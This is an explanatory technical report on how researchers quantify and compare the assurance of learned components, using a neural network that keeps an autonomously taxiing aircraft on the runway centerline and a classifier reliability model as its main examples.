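# Quantifying and Comparing the Assurance of Learning-Enabled Components

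## What does it mean to quantify the assurance of a learning-enabled component?

A learning-enabled component is one whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. A larger system that contains one is a learning-enabled system. In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a component or system has a stated property, such as working for the length of a flight. Aircraft makers must give regulators this confidence before the public may rely on their product, and they have established methods of doing so for conventional software. Those methods are poorly suited to learned behavior, and since the late 2010s researchers have tried to provide the missing assurance in numerical form.

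Several papers on the subject use the same example, an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) describes how the aircraft steers. A camera on the wing, pointed toward the nose, sends each frame to a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance from the nose wheel to the runway centerline, negative if the aircraft is left of the line and positive if it is right of it. A conventional controller converts the estimate into steering commands. The network is the learning-enabled component, and the whole aircraft is the learning-enabled system.

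Training ended before the network went into use, so the same image always yields the same estimate. The definition in *Assured Autonomy*, a program description from the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, also covers components that keep learning in service. However, the American and European aviation authorities will at first consider only networks that have stopped learning, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

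Asaadi and colleagues distinguish errors from failures. An error is any gap between the estimate and the true distance, and there nearly always is one. It may count as a failure once it exceeds a bound that the engineers have set. Even then, the aircraft may be fine. One bad estimate among hundreds of good ones might only twitch the nose wheel, while a long run of modest errors to the same side could take the aircraft off the pavement. The same network could therefore be safe in one aircraft and unsafe in another, which is why Neogi (2024) warns in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* that safety "is not an intrinsic property of an ML component".

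### Why the usual route to confidence breaks down

For conventional software, confidence starts from written requirements. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes the process used in civil aviation. Engineers first refine the requirements into what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, which is precise enough to check. It consists of a condition ψ on the program's starting state and a condition φ on its final state. The program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it terminates with φ true. Because φ defines what the program should do, it also defines what counts as misbehavior. The engineers then turn the specification into a design and the design into code, and at each step they must show which requirement each piece serves. Finally, they test the code and measure how much of it the tests exercise. For the most critical airborne software,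 the standard DO-178C requires, among other things, tests that drive every decision in the code to each of its possible outcomes.

The centerline network's output is easy to specify, since the estimate should lie within a given number of meters of the truth, but its input is hard to specify. An image of 360 by 200 pixels in three colors consists of 216,000 values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them depict a runway with the centerline two meters to the left. A collection of example images takes the place of the missing rule, which Goodloe describes by saying that "the data is the algorithm".

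Tracing also fails, because no one can link a requirement to a particular weight among two million the way a programmer can point to the line of code that implements it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, lists this among the gaps in current certification, because the machine develops the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to functional needs.

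Coverage is also a poor measure for neural networks, because it is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case, such as one photograph of a runway, can produce 100% coverage.

Another option is to test the network on many images. Neogi compares this with testing a physical part. Physical materials behave continuously, so testing a bracket under a few loads supports conclusions about the loads in between. A limited set of tests on a learned component does not support such conclusions, because a network that classifies images may change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that a high score on held-back test images may also be overconfident, because it rests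 on the assumption that most future data will resemble past data.

The breakdown is partial, though, because some learned components replace a function that engineers already knew how to specify, and Goodloe expects the established methods to adapt to those. In one such case, described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins Aerospace built a compact network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of a slower conventional algorithm, and agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how to show that it complies with the rules. The company picked the function partly because advice to a pilot carries little risk. Perception, the centerline network's task, is harder because its only full specification is the data. Engineers can still gather statistical evidence of how the network behaves.

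### Four things that share a name

Quantified assurance can mean any of four things. The table shows how an engineer might state each one for the centerline network, using invented figures.

| What the statement expresses | The statement |
|---|---|
| Measured performance | On 5,000 test images, the estimates were off by 0.4 meters on average. |
| Failure probability | At this airport, the chance that the next estimate is off by more than 2 meters is 1 in 10,000. |
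| Confidence in a claim about the failure probability | The test results give 95% confidence that this chance is below 1 in 1,000. |
| Rigor of the process | The developer built and checked the network to software level D. |

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a framework for estimating how learned components perform in the field, uses "performance" only for scores measured on past tests, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector finds. It uses "reliability" for the probability that the component behaves correctly in a given situation. Two components with the same performance can differ greatly in reliability. For example, one network might always be off by 0.4 meters, while another is exact on nineteen images out of twenty and off by 8 meters on the twentieth. Both have an average error of 0.4 meters, but if the error must stay within 2 meters, the first never fails and the second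 fails on 5% of images.

A failure probability concerns images that the camera has not yet taken, so nobody can measure it directly. It means little without the conditions of use and a unit, such as an image, a taxi run or an hour. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes a model of this probability that combines information about the conditions of use with evidence of robustness, the degree to which an output stays correct when the input changes slightly.

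Confidence matters because an estimate of a failure probability can rest on much evidence or on little. Suppose one network has handled 8 images and another has handled 998, both without a failure. Herd and colleagues express the uncertainty that remains after n observations as W/(n + W), where W is a constant that usually equals the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, success and failure, W is 2, so the uncertainty is 2/10, or 0.2, for the first network and 2/1,000, or 0.002, for the second.

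That formula accounts only for the amount of evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how engineers should argue that a system is fit for use, separately treats doubt about whether the statistical model is valid and whether the testers applied it properly. This doubt is probably the bigger problem for learned components, because more testing under a mistaken assumption does not reduce it.

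The software levels in DO-178C describe rigor of process, not a failure rate. They run from A to E and, as *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains, correspond to how bad a failure could be, from catastrophic to no effect on safety. The level sets how thoroughly the developer must work. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) therefore separates it from numerical safety requirements such as the probability of an erroneous output. Neogi grants that careful work probably leads to better components, but that correlation is not enough on its own to establish assurance. The FAA has voiced a similar worry that the draft machine-learning standard focuses on the development process at the expense of the finished network.

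### What the number is about

Quantifying assurance requires first stating exactly what the confidence is for, which is called the assurance property. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, a companion paper on the whole aircraft, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) use the property that the true distance from the centerline stays below 2 meters on either side. Their industrial partners drew the performance objectives from interviews with professional pilots. The assurance measure is the probability that the property holds, Pr(|CTE| < 2 m), where CTE is the true cross-track error. A measure can also be a whole probability distribution. For the accuracy of the network alone, it is the distribution of the error, whose spread shows how unsure one should be. The taxiing experiments quantify both measures.

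An assurance measure therefore fits two rows of the table, because it is both a probability that something goes right and a degree of belief that changes as evidence comes in. Researchers have not agreed on how to handle claims that already contain a probability, such as "the chance of exceeding 2 meters is below 1 in 1,000". Asaadi and colleagues assign such a claim a measure of either 0 or 1, while *Assurance 2.0* would attach a further level of confidence to it. A reader who sees "95%" in this field has to check which convention it follows.

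The conditions of use matter as much as the property. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a component will meet in service. A situation is one combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn, within which the failure rate is roughly constant. Multiplying each situation's failure rate by its share of the profile and summing gives an overall rate. Suppose the centerline network fails on 1 image in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. At an airport with fog 5% of the time, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. At an airport with fog 20% of the time, the same network's overall rate is about 21 in 10,000.

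The foggier airport is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a component receives in use and those used to train or test it. The shift is mild if engineers have already measured the failure rate in fog, because they can redo the sum. But if the aircraft encounters snow and nobody has tested it in snow, they have no failure rate to put into the sum.

All of this feeds into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Most assurance cases are prose and diagrams for people to approve before the system enters service. Asaadi and colleagues want a number as well, because onboard software can act on a falling probability during a mission, for instance by stopping the aircraft, but can't act on a written argument. They also object that earlier attempts to score assurance cases looked at the structure of the argument,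 relied on subjective inputs and left out the system itself. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), a later paper on the taxiing aircraft, uses safety measurements to revise the risk assessment behind the safety case.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

The assurance measure traces back to Assured Autonomy, a research program on the safety of systems that learn, which DARPA (2017) announced in August 2017. A popular idea at the time was to count accidents per thousand miles for human-operated vehicles and show by physical trials that autonomous ones did no worse. DARPA considered this prohibitive. *Assured Autonomy*, the program manager's briefing (Neema, 2017), cited a RAND Corporation estimate that it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation could cut the number of trials, but in DARPA's judgment it offered very little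 confidence about rare, severe events. Existing standards were also flawed because they assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service.

The program's answer was "continual assurance", in which engineers would give assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor and update it in operation as the system and its surroundings changed. Neema's slides distinguish ordinary evidence from "conditional evidence", which appears to mean evidence that holds only while certain assumptions do, with onboard monitors to check those assumptions. One diagram places an "Assurance Measure" inside the learning-enabled system's architecture, though the slides give no formula for it. The announcement also promised "a measure of assurance that can also evolve with the system".

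The briefing's illustrative targets were ambitious. Starting from 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, the three phases were to reduce the number to a tenth, a hundredth and finally a thousandth. The schedule ran from 2018 to 2022.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai did their taxiing work under this program, and Boeing supplied a simulator and a small test aircraft for its airfield demonstrations. The first phase had ended by the time DARPA published *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The test aircraft had detected an obstacle and steered around it, and had stopped when something obscured its camera. Other teams had worked with a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. These demonstrations showed particular responses, and DARPA's account of them gives no failure rates. Neema said that important work remained before the technology would be eligible for real-world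 deployment. Ellis and colleagues later credited the program with advances in formal methods and in monitoring during operation, but noted that nobody had a systematic understanding of the gaps.

DARPA has since taken up a version of the same problem for generative AI in *AIQ* (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), a program to test whether mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee what a model will and will not do. A year into the program, its manager, Shafto, wrote in a keynote abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

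This history raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether anyone can obtain a trustworthy number for the assurance of a learned component, at the failure rates that safety requires and for the conditions in which it will operate. The second is whether anyone can compare two components that each have such a number. For example, one centerline network may have a failure rate per image, measured on clear afternoons, while another has a failure rate per taxi run, measured over a whole winter. A buyer would learn almost nothing from comparing the two rates until someone had converted the units and matched the weather.

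## How can a component's errors be turned into a probability that a requirement holds?

In 2019, Asaadi and colleagues assigned probabilities to the errors of the centerline network alone, and in 2020 to the position of the whole aircraft. Both times, they fitted a second statistical model to images for which a simulator supplied the aircraft's true position. They then ran this model alongside the network on images for which a real aircraft would have only the network's estimate of its position.

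### The error on a single image

The simplest way to get a probability from errors is to count how often they exceed a limit. If 1% of test images produce an error above 2 meters, the next image has about a 1% chance of doing so. But counting assigns every image the same probability, even one unlike any in the test set. In 2019 the researchers therefore used a Gaussian process, which predicts the error on a new image from the known errors on similar images. Its margin of uncertainty is wider when those images are less similar to the new one.

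The method assumes that the errors on any set of images jointly follow a normal distribution with mean zero. A covariance function sets how closely the errors on two images go together. The researchers chose the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two images' descriptions, s is the typical size of an error, and ℓ controls how fast the similarity fades. If E lists the known errors on images X, the errors on new images X′ have

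mean = K(X′,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ E

covariance = K(X′,X′) − K(X′,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ K(X,X′)

where each K is a table of covariances between two sets of images. The mean is a weighted sum of the known errors. The covariance starts from the uncertainty before any data and subtracts what the known images explain.

As an invented example, suppose there is only one known image, the network was off by 0.8 meters on it, and s is 1 meter. If a new image has a correlation of 0.9 with the known one, its predicted error has a mean of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 meters and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 meters. The area under this normal curve between −2 and 2 meters is 0.998, so the error has a 99.8% probability of staying within a 2-meter bound.

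If the correlation is only 0.1, the mean falls to 0.08 meters, the standard deviation rises to almost 1 meter, and the probability is about 95%. For an image this unfamiliar, the probability comes almost entirely from s, the modeler's assumption about typical errors. With s at 2 meters, it would be 68%.

Raw images have far too many values for this calculation, so the researchers summarized each image by the outputs of the network's first layer after those that scan for local patterns. They reduced these outputs with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. They then grouped similar images with a clustering method such as k-means and used the groups to choose which examples to give the Gaussian process.

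All the images were screen captures from a commercial flight simulator. The network had trained on images of one airport at noon in clear weather. The researchers ran it on 5,600 images set at noon in clear or overcast weather, and gave the Gaussian process 600 of them and the network's errors on them. They then tested the Gaussian process on other images from the same two conditions, and on images set at noon in fog and at 6 pm in clear weather.

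If the margins are right, about 68% of the actual errors should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. In the familiar conditions, 68% and 91% did, which the researchers considered reasonably accurate. But 9% of errors fell outside the wider margin, nearly twice the 5% expected under a normal curve. The researchers checked coverage only up to two standard deviations, and safety requirements usually concern much rarer events. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-million error lies almost five standard deviations from the mean.

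In one clear-noon run, the margins were very wide for roughly the first 350 of 1,200 images, and some errors fell outside even those. The researchers concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process was trustworthy there, and suspected that their 600 examples had covered that part of the environment too thinly. Yet these images came from the same conditions in which the network had trained. A wide margin can therefore mean either that the conditions are new to the network or just that the Gaussian process was fitted to too few examples.

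The margins tended to be noticeably larger in fog and at 6 pm, which suggests that the method could serve as an alarm. If the margin exceeds a limit set in familiar conditions, the images have probably drifted away from the training data. But the alarm depends on features that the network extracts. If the network reduces two very different scenes to nearly the same list of numbers, the Gaussian process will treat them as alike and produce a narrow margin for both.

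The 2019 study did not report a probability that the network meets a requirement, because nobody had set an accuracy requirement for it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) later addressed how to connect such performance requirements to a safety assessment of the whole system. The 2019 researchers expected their method to work for networks that learn offline from labeled examples, where each output can be compared with a known true value. They left reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and reward, to future work.

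### The position of the moving aircraft

Whether the aircraft keeps to the line also depends on its controller and its inertia. In the 2020 study, Asaadi and colleagues therefore used a dynamic Bayesian network to estimate the aircraft's true position from everything the onboard software can observe. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. A dynamic one repeats the set at every time step and adds arrows from each step to the next.

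The uncertain variable in the taxiing model is the true cross-track error. The researchers divided it into nine intervals, seven inside the 2-meter limits and one beyond each limit. The observable variables are the camera image, the network's estimates of the cross-track error and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the runway), and a yes-or-no flag for abnormal images.

At each step, the model first predicts where the aircraft is likely to be from its previous distribution and the estimates the network passed to the controller, using transition probabilities fitted to simulated runs. It then updates this prediction with the current image. Because a Gaussian process would have needed a lot of computation on images, the researchers replaced it with 280 decision trees, which sort images by a series of simple rules and together assign a probability to each of the nine intervals.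 If the flag marks the image as abnormal, the image counts for less as evidence of position. The assurance measure, Pr(|CTE| < 2 m), is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner intervals.

The model can also forecast without new observations by running forward six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about 2 seconds in total. That is roughly how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway sideways after crossing the 2-meter limit. The forecast's spread grows with time.

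In the plotted test scenario, the measure was about 95%. It describes what can be inferred from the model at a given moment about the aircraft's position, and does not mean that the aircraft strays on 5% of runs. In that scenario, the interval with the highest probability under the model contained the true position.

The aircraft needs a threshold to act on the measure. The researchers decided that the claim of safe taxiing fails once the modeled probability that the aircraft is beyond 2 meters reaches 30%. Onboard software then translated the measure into commands to continue, slow down or stop. They based the threshold on the engineering judgment of their industrial partners, who wanted to avoid runway overruns without stopping too often. If the only aim is to minimize expected loss, stopping at 30% implies that missing a violation is about 2.3 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily (0.7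 divided by 0.3).

The threshold also works poorly with the intervals. The researchers designed the model to produce a uniform distribution for unfamiliar observations, which they saw as an advantage. But seven of the nine intervals lie within the limits, so a uniform distribution gives an assurance measure of 7/9, or 78%. The probability of a violation is then 22%, which is too low to trigger the threshold, so the aircraft could keep taxiing even if the model had no useful evidence.

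### How well the model detected violations

The researchers built the model from about 37,000 simulated images. They tested it with two versions of the perception network with the same architecture but different training conditions. To judge whether the aircraft was within 2 meters of the line, they either used the network's estimate directly or applied the 30% rule to the model's output, and they compared the two methods for each test condition. Sensitivity is the share of safe moments judged safe, and specificity is the share of violations judged to be violations.

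| Network's training conditions | Test condition | Sensitivity, network | Sensitivity, model | Specificity, network | Specificity, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
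| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The most striking result is in the fourth row, where the network trained only in clear weather missed 99% of violations under an overcast sky. Its perfect sensitivity means little, because a device that always reports "within limits" would score the same. The model caught 99% of the violations but raised a false alarm in 20% of safe moments. The same network also missed 80% of violations in clear weather at 11:45 am, so unfamiliar weather does not fully explain its errors. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the network's estimates may be biased in these conditions.

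The table does not show that the first network is much better than the second, because no condition has complete scores for both. The difference in scores could come from the training, the test conditions, or both.

The table also doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. A model that assigned 71% to every safe moment and 69% to every violation would score perfectly on both, although its probabilities would be badly wrong. Checking a figure such as 95% would require collecting many moments at which the model gave 95% and counting how often the aircraft was within the limits. The 2019 study came closer to such a check by giving the shares of errors that fell within one and two standard deviations.

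### Assurance for the measuring model

An engineer who accepts the 95% is relying on the model that produced it. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that once this model runs on the aircraft, it is a software component to which their own method applies. They use its sensitivity and specificity as its assurance measures and leave the reliability of its software implementation to future work.

This could go on forever, with each model needing another to justify trusting it. They answer that the Bayesian network is relatively simple and abstract, so people can inspect it and formal methods can check it. That is plausible for a diagram with a handful of variables, but less convincing for the 280 decision trees, which also learned from images and are in effect a second perception component. The trees may account for much of the model's advantage in the table, and they could fail in snow for the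 same reason as the perception network.

The simulator is another shared weakness. It supplied the images for both models and the true positions the researchers used to score them. Real cameras add glare, dirt and vibration, and the aircraft's exact position is not directly available on a real runway. The figures are therefore evidence about simulated taxiing, and applying them to an airport requires an argument that the simulator is realistic enough. The researchers reported difficulty getting enough useful data and called their validation "admittedly not exhaustive".

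The group later moved toward using the numbers to track changes in risk, and a slide on its risk models states that "the goal is insight, not numbers". *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) presented a display for the taxiing aircraft that showed the forecast uncertainty in its position, the probability of crossing the limit, and warnings about abnormal images. The examples included an intersection without a centerline and shadows across the runway.

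A year later, Denney and Pai used an invented example to show how evidence from operations could be used to revise such a risk model. One safeguard on the aircraft disengages the learned perception function when it goes wrong. It works in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives an initial estimate of 0.75. The airport then allows larger deviations before the safeguard acts, to move aircraft along faster, and the safeguard works in 6 of the next 10 taxi operations. Pooling the results gives 30 successes in 42 trials, or 0.714. With a matching update to how often the runway markings are obscured, the probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49. If the airport also lets the emergency brake act later, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which exceeds the safety target even if no accident has happened.

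The example also shows that a precise-looking ratio can rest on little data. The first estimate of 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.075, about twice the drop to 0.714. The prototype software passes only the averages through the risk model, so the result leaves out this uncertainty, though the authors plan to include it in later versions. They acknowledge "legitimate concerns" about quantifying rare events and see ratios as a step toward avoiding them. A ratio helps when the same mistake inflates both figures equally, but not when the change between them is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

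### A probability for a whole taxi run

The dynamic Bayesian network gives a probability at each moment during operation. A regulator would also want a probability for a whole run before the aircraft enters service. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) computed one for TaxiNet, a 24-layer Boeing network for the same task. They needed only a table of how often the network confuses one position with another, not a model of the camera or access to the network's internals.

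The study sorted 11,108 images from Boeing into five positions and three headings. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of them, and the network classified the heading correctly in 4,748 of those, a probability of 0.675. When the aircraft is on the centerline, the network classifies its position correctly with a probability of 0.842. The study treats the two results as independent, which gives a probability of about 0.57 that both are correct.

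Each reading leads the controller to a fixed action, and each action moves the aircraft to a new position and heading. The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end more than 8 meters from the centerline, including those on which the aircraft recovers from a bad reading.

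The researchers also tested a safeguard that rejects images when the network's internal activity resembles its activity during earlier mistakes. About 82% of images passed. Among those, accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway fell. Because the table comes from a sample, they also computed confidence intervals, but could do so for only four time steps within a two-hour limit. The intervals also leave out any type of mistake that did not appear in the data. In 2,101 images of an aircraft angled to one side, the network never reported the opposite side, so the calculation gives that mistake a probability of zero.

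All of this assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested how much that assumption matters by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far over 40 time steps, for an aircraft that very probably starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead. It was 0.030 in bright light, 0.551 in the dark, and 0.307 when they pooled the images. Pooling therefore overstates the probability about tenfold in bright light and gives only slightly more than half the correct figure in the dark.

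The order of conditions also mattered. Twenty bright steps followed by twenty dark ones gave 0.323, and the reverse gave 0.368, probably because an aircraft that starts in the dark is already off-center when the light improves. Watson and colleagues proved a bound for cases where the order isn't known in advance. If every stretch of the run has an error probability of at most ε, and the distribution of positions meets the same condition after each stretch as before it, then k stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 0.03, the bound for ten stretches is about 0.26.

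These figures can't be compared with the 95% from 2020, because that figure applied to a different network and a 2-meter limit at one moment, rather than a larger deviation at any point in 40 steps.

Other recent studies replace the table with a learned model that generates possible camera images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a lower bound on the probability of safe taxiing, using an image generator trained on 20,000 simulated views. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a way to check such a generator by testing whether the perception network's position estimates follow the same pattern on generated images as on held-out ones. It applies this check to taxiing, but carries out the full safety calculation only for an emergency-braking task. *Conformal Safety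 Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee to the network's estimates in a simulated taxiing setup.

### Whether the model still holds somewhere new

All these methods fit a model in one environment, but the aircraft may operate in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) separately quantify whether the model still applies. They first divide the possible positions into small tiles and record what the perception system reports in each. For each report, they compute a range of plausible probabilities rather than a single one, and a model checker finds the lowest chance of safe behavior within those ranges. They then collect new data in the second environment and calculate the probability that the true values there lie within the old ranges.

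The result is a claim in two parts, for example "with 70% confidence in the model, the chance of success is at least 58%". Raising the confidence lowers the guaranteed chance of success, because wider ranges are more likely to cover the new environment but also include worse cases.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target and on a standard control problem in which a car climbs a hill, but not on taxiing. In the first task, the agent always succeeded in the original environment, although the method guaranteed only 58% success. On new data from that environment, confidence in the model was between 0.65 and 0.78. In each of ten altered environments, where the agent's success rate ranged from 3% to 50%, the confidence was zero.

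Two choices helped make this separation look clean. First, each reported confidence is the median over all the tiles, so up to half of the tiles may be worse, whereas the accompanying theorem covers the most conservative version of the method. Second, Peper and colleagues left out the milder alterations because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model's range. For a taxiing aircraft, these might well include light mist or early dusk.

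## How is a failure probability estimated for the conditions of use?

The taxiing studies mostly treated their images as a fair sample of what the aircraft's camera would see. Anyone estimating a failure probability for real use has to justify that assumption. Two methods build the conditions of use into the calculation. The reliability assessment model of Dong and colleagues divides all possible inputs into tiny cells, and CUBICS divides them into situations that a person could name, such as rain at night. Both weight each part's failure rate by its share of the operational profile, as in the example of the foggy airport.

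### Dividing the inputs into cells

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang, Bharti and colleagues, deals with classifiers, which assign each input to one of several categories. It estimates the probability λ that a classifier mislabels the next random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels the input x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x. The integral adds up the density over all inputs the classifier gets wrong. λ is a failure probability per input, so converting it to a rate per hour or per mission requires more information.

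Nobody knows I(x) or Op(x) for every possible input, so the researchers replace the integral with a sum over small cells:

λ = Σ wᵢ λᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell.

The worked example comes from a challenge set by the rail technology company Siemens Mobility. Points are scattered over a square with sides of length 1, and each belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green signals. A classifier must predict a point's class from its two coordinates. The challenge is to state an upper bound on the probability that the classifier gets the next point wrong.

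The closest two points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers first divide the square into cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells. Because a cell is narrower than that distance, they assume that every point in it has the same true label.

They then estimate the weights with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each data point and averages the bumps into a density. A cell's weight is the density at its center multiplied by the cell's area (0.000016).

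To estimate a cell's misclassification rate, the method needs the cell's true label. If the cell contains known data points of only one class, the method uses their label. If the cell is empty, it runs the classifier on random points in the cell and takes the majority answer as the true label. If the cell contains points of both classes, it sets the rate to 1, the most pessimistic value. For every other cell, it draws random points and counts how often the classifier's answer differs from the cell's label.

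The last step is to multiply each cell's estimated error probability by its weight and add the results. For the Siemens example, this gives an estimate of 0.0049, or about one error in 200 inputs. An unweighted average over the cells gives 0.0030. The weights raise the estimate by about 64% because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, which runs through the middle of the square, where points are also most common.

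The researchers repeated the exercise on two other artificial datasets, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted average | Estimate of λ | Published 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

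The estimates are lower than the test errors by a factor of almost four in the Siemens example and almost ten with sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the classifiers. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is itself a simpler estimate of λ, and the two figures should roughly agree unless the test sets were very small.

The treatment of empty cells could explain much of the gap. If the classifier mislabels every point in an empty cell, the majority answer is also wrong, so the method compares the classifier with its own mistake and records a rate of zero. With two classes, the recorded rate for an empty cell cannot exceed one half. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse dataset and smallest for the dense one.

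### The published confidence bounds

The bounds in the table are very close to the estimates. In the Siemens example, the bound exceeds the estimate by 0.000008, which is 1.96 times the listed variance of 0.000004, rounded. However, the article's formula multiplies 1.96 by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which would give a bound of 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, contains the same bounds and the same mismatch.

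The column headed "variance" probably contains standard deviations, judging from the size of the numbers. If it doesn't, the bounds are wrong. An unweighted average of 0.002982 over 62,500 cells is equivalent to about 186 cells that the classifier gets entirely wrong, and these have an average weight of about 0.000026. If each weight is uncertain by 1% and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √186 × 0.000026 × 0.01, or roughly 0.0000035, about the size of the number in the column. If that number were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002, and each weight would have to be uncertain by more than five times its own value.

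So the published bounds probably follow from the formula, but they are too tight to believe because the calculation treats the errors in different cells as independent, which lets them largely cancel out. In the Siemens example, the bumps that determine the weights have a width parameter of 0.2, which is 50 times the width of a cell. Neighboring cells therefore get their weights from nearly the same data points, and if one weight is too low, those around it probably are too. If all the errors went in the same direction, the standard deviation calculated above would be about 14 times as large.

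Even with that correction, the bound would be far below the test error, because this kind of confidence bound accounts only for random error, not for systematic mistakes such as labeling cells with the classifier's own answers.

### The seven assumptions

The method depends on seven assumptions, which the researchers state openly:

1. Inputs with different true labels are at least some minimum distance apart, and the existing data are sufficient to estimate that distance.
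2. The existing data are a sample from the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a cell smaller than the minimum distance have the same true label.
4. In every cell, the classifier is more accurate than random guessing.
5. Within a cell, all inputs are equally likely.
6. The weights and misclassification rates of the cells are independent of each other.
7. For images, nearly all the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of the cells, so errors in the weights and rates are negligible.

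The second assumption is often false, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Developers usually balance their training data so that the network sees enough of every category, including rare ones. But a dataset with equal numbers of clear and foggy images would misrepresent an airport that has fog on one day in twenty. The researchers say their model doesn't need this assumption if other information about the profile is available.

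The fourth assumption is weak because it fails where it matters most, in cells filled entirely with errors. The majority answer hides those errors, and an engineer can't find the cells without collecting labeled data from them. The sixth and seventh assumptions mainly affect the confidence bound. The seventh leaves any error in the operational profile out of the stated uncertainty, so a bound for images could be narrow even if the profile describes the wrong airport.

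### What changes for images

An image has far more coordinates than the square's two because every pixel has its own value. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels. Dividing each pixel's range in half would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits. Almost all of these cells would contain meaningless noise, and no dataset could supply weights for them.

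Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the profile in a compressed space. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers and can turn the list back into an image. The list has 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. They fit the density to these lists, turn each one back into a clean image, and treat the region around that image as a cell. For MNIST, a cell contains every image in which each pixel differs from the clean image's by at most 0.3.

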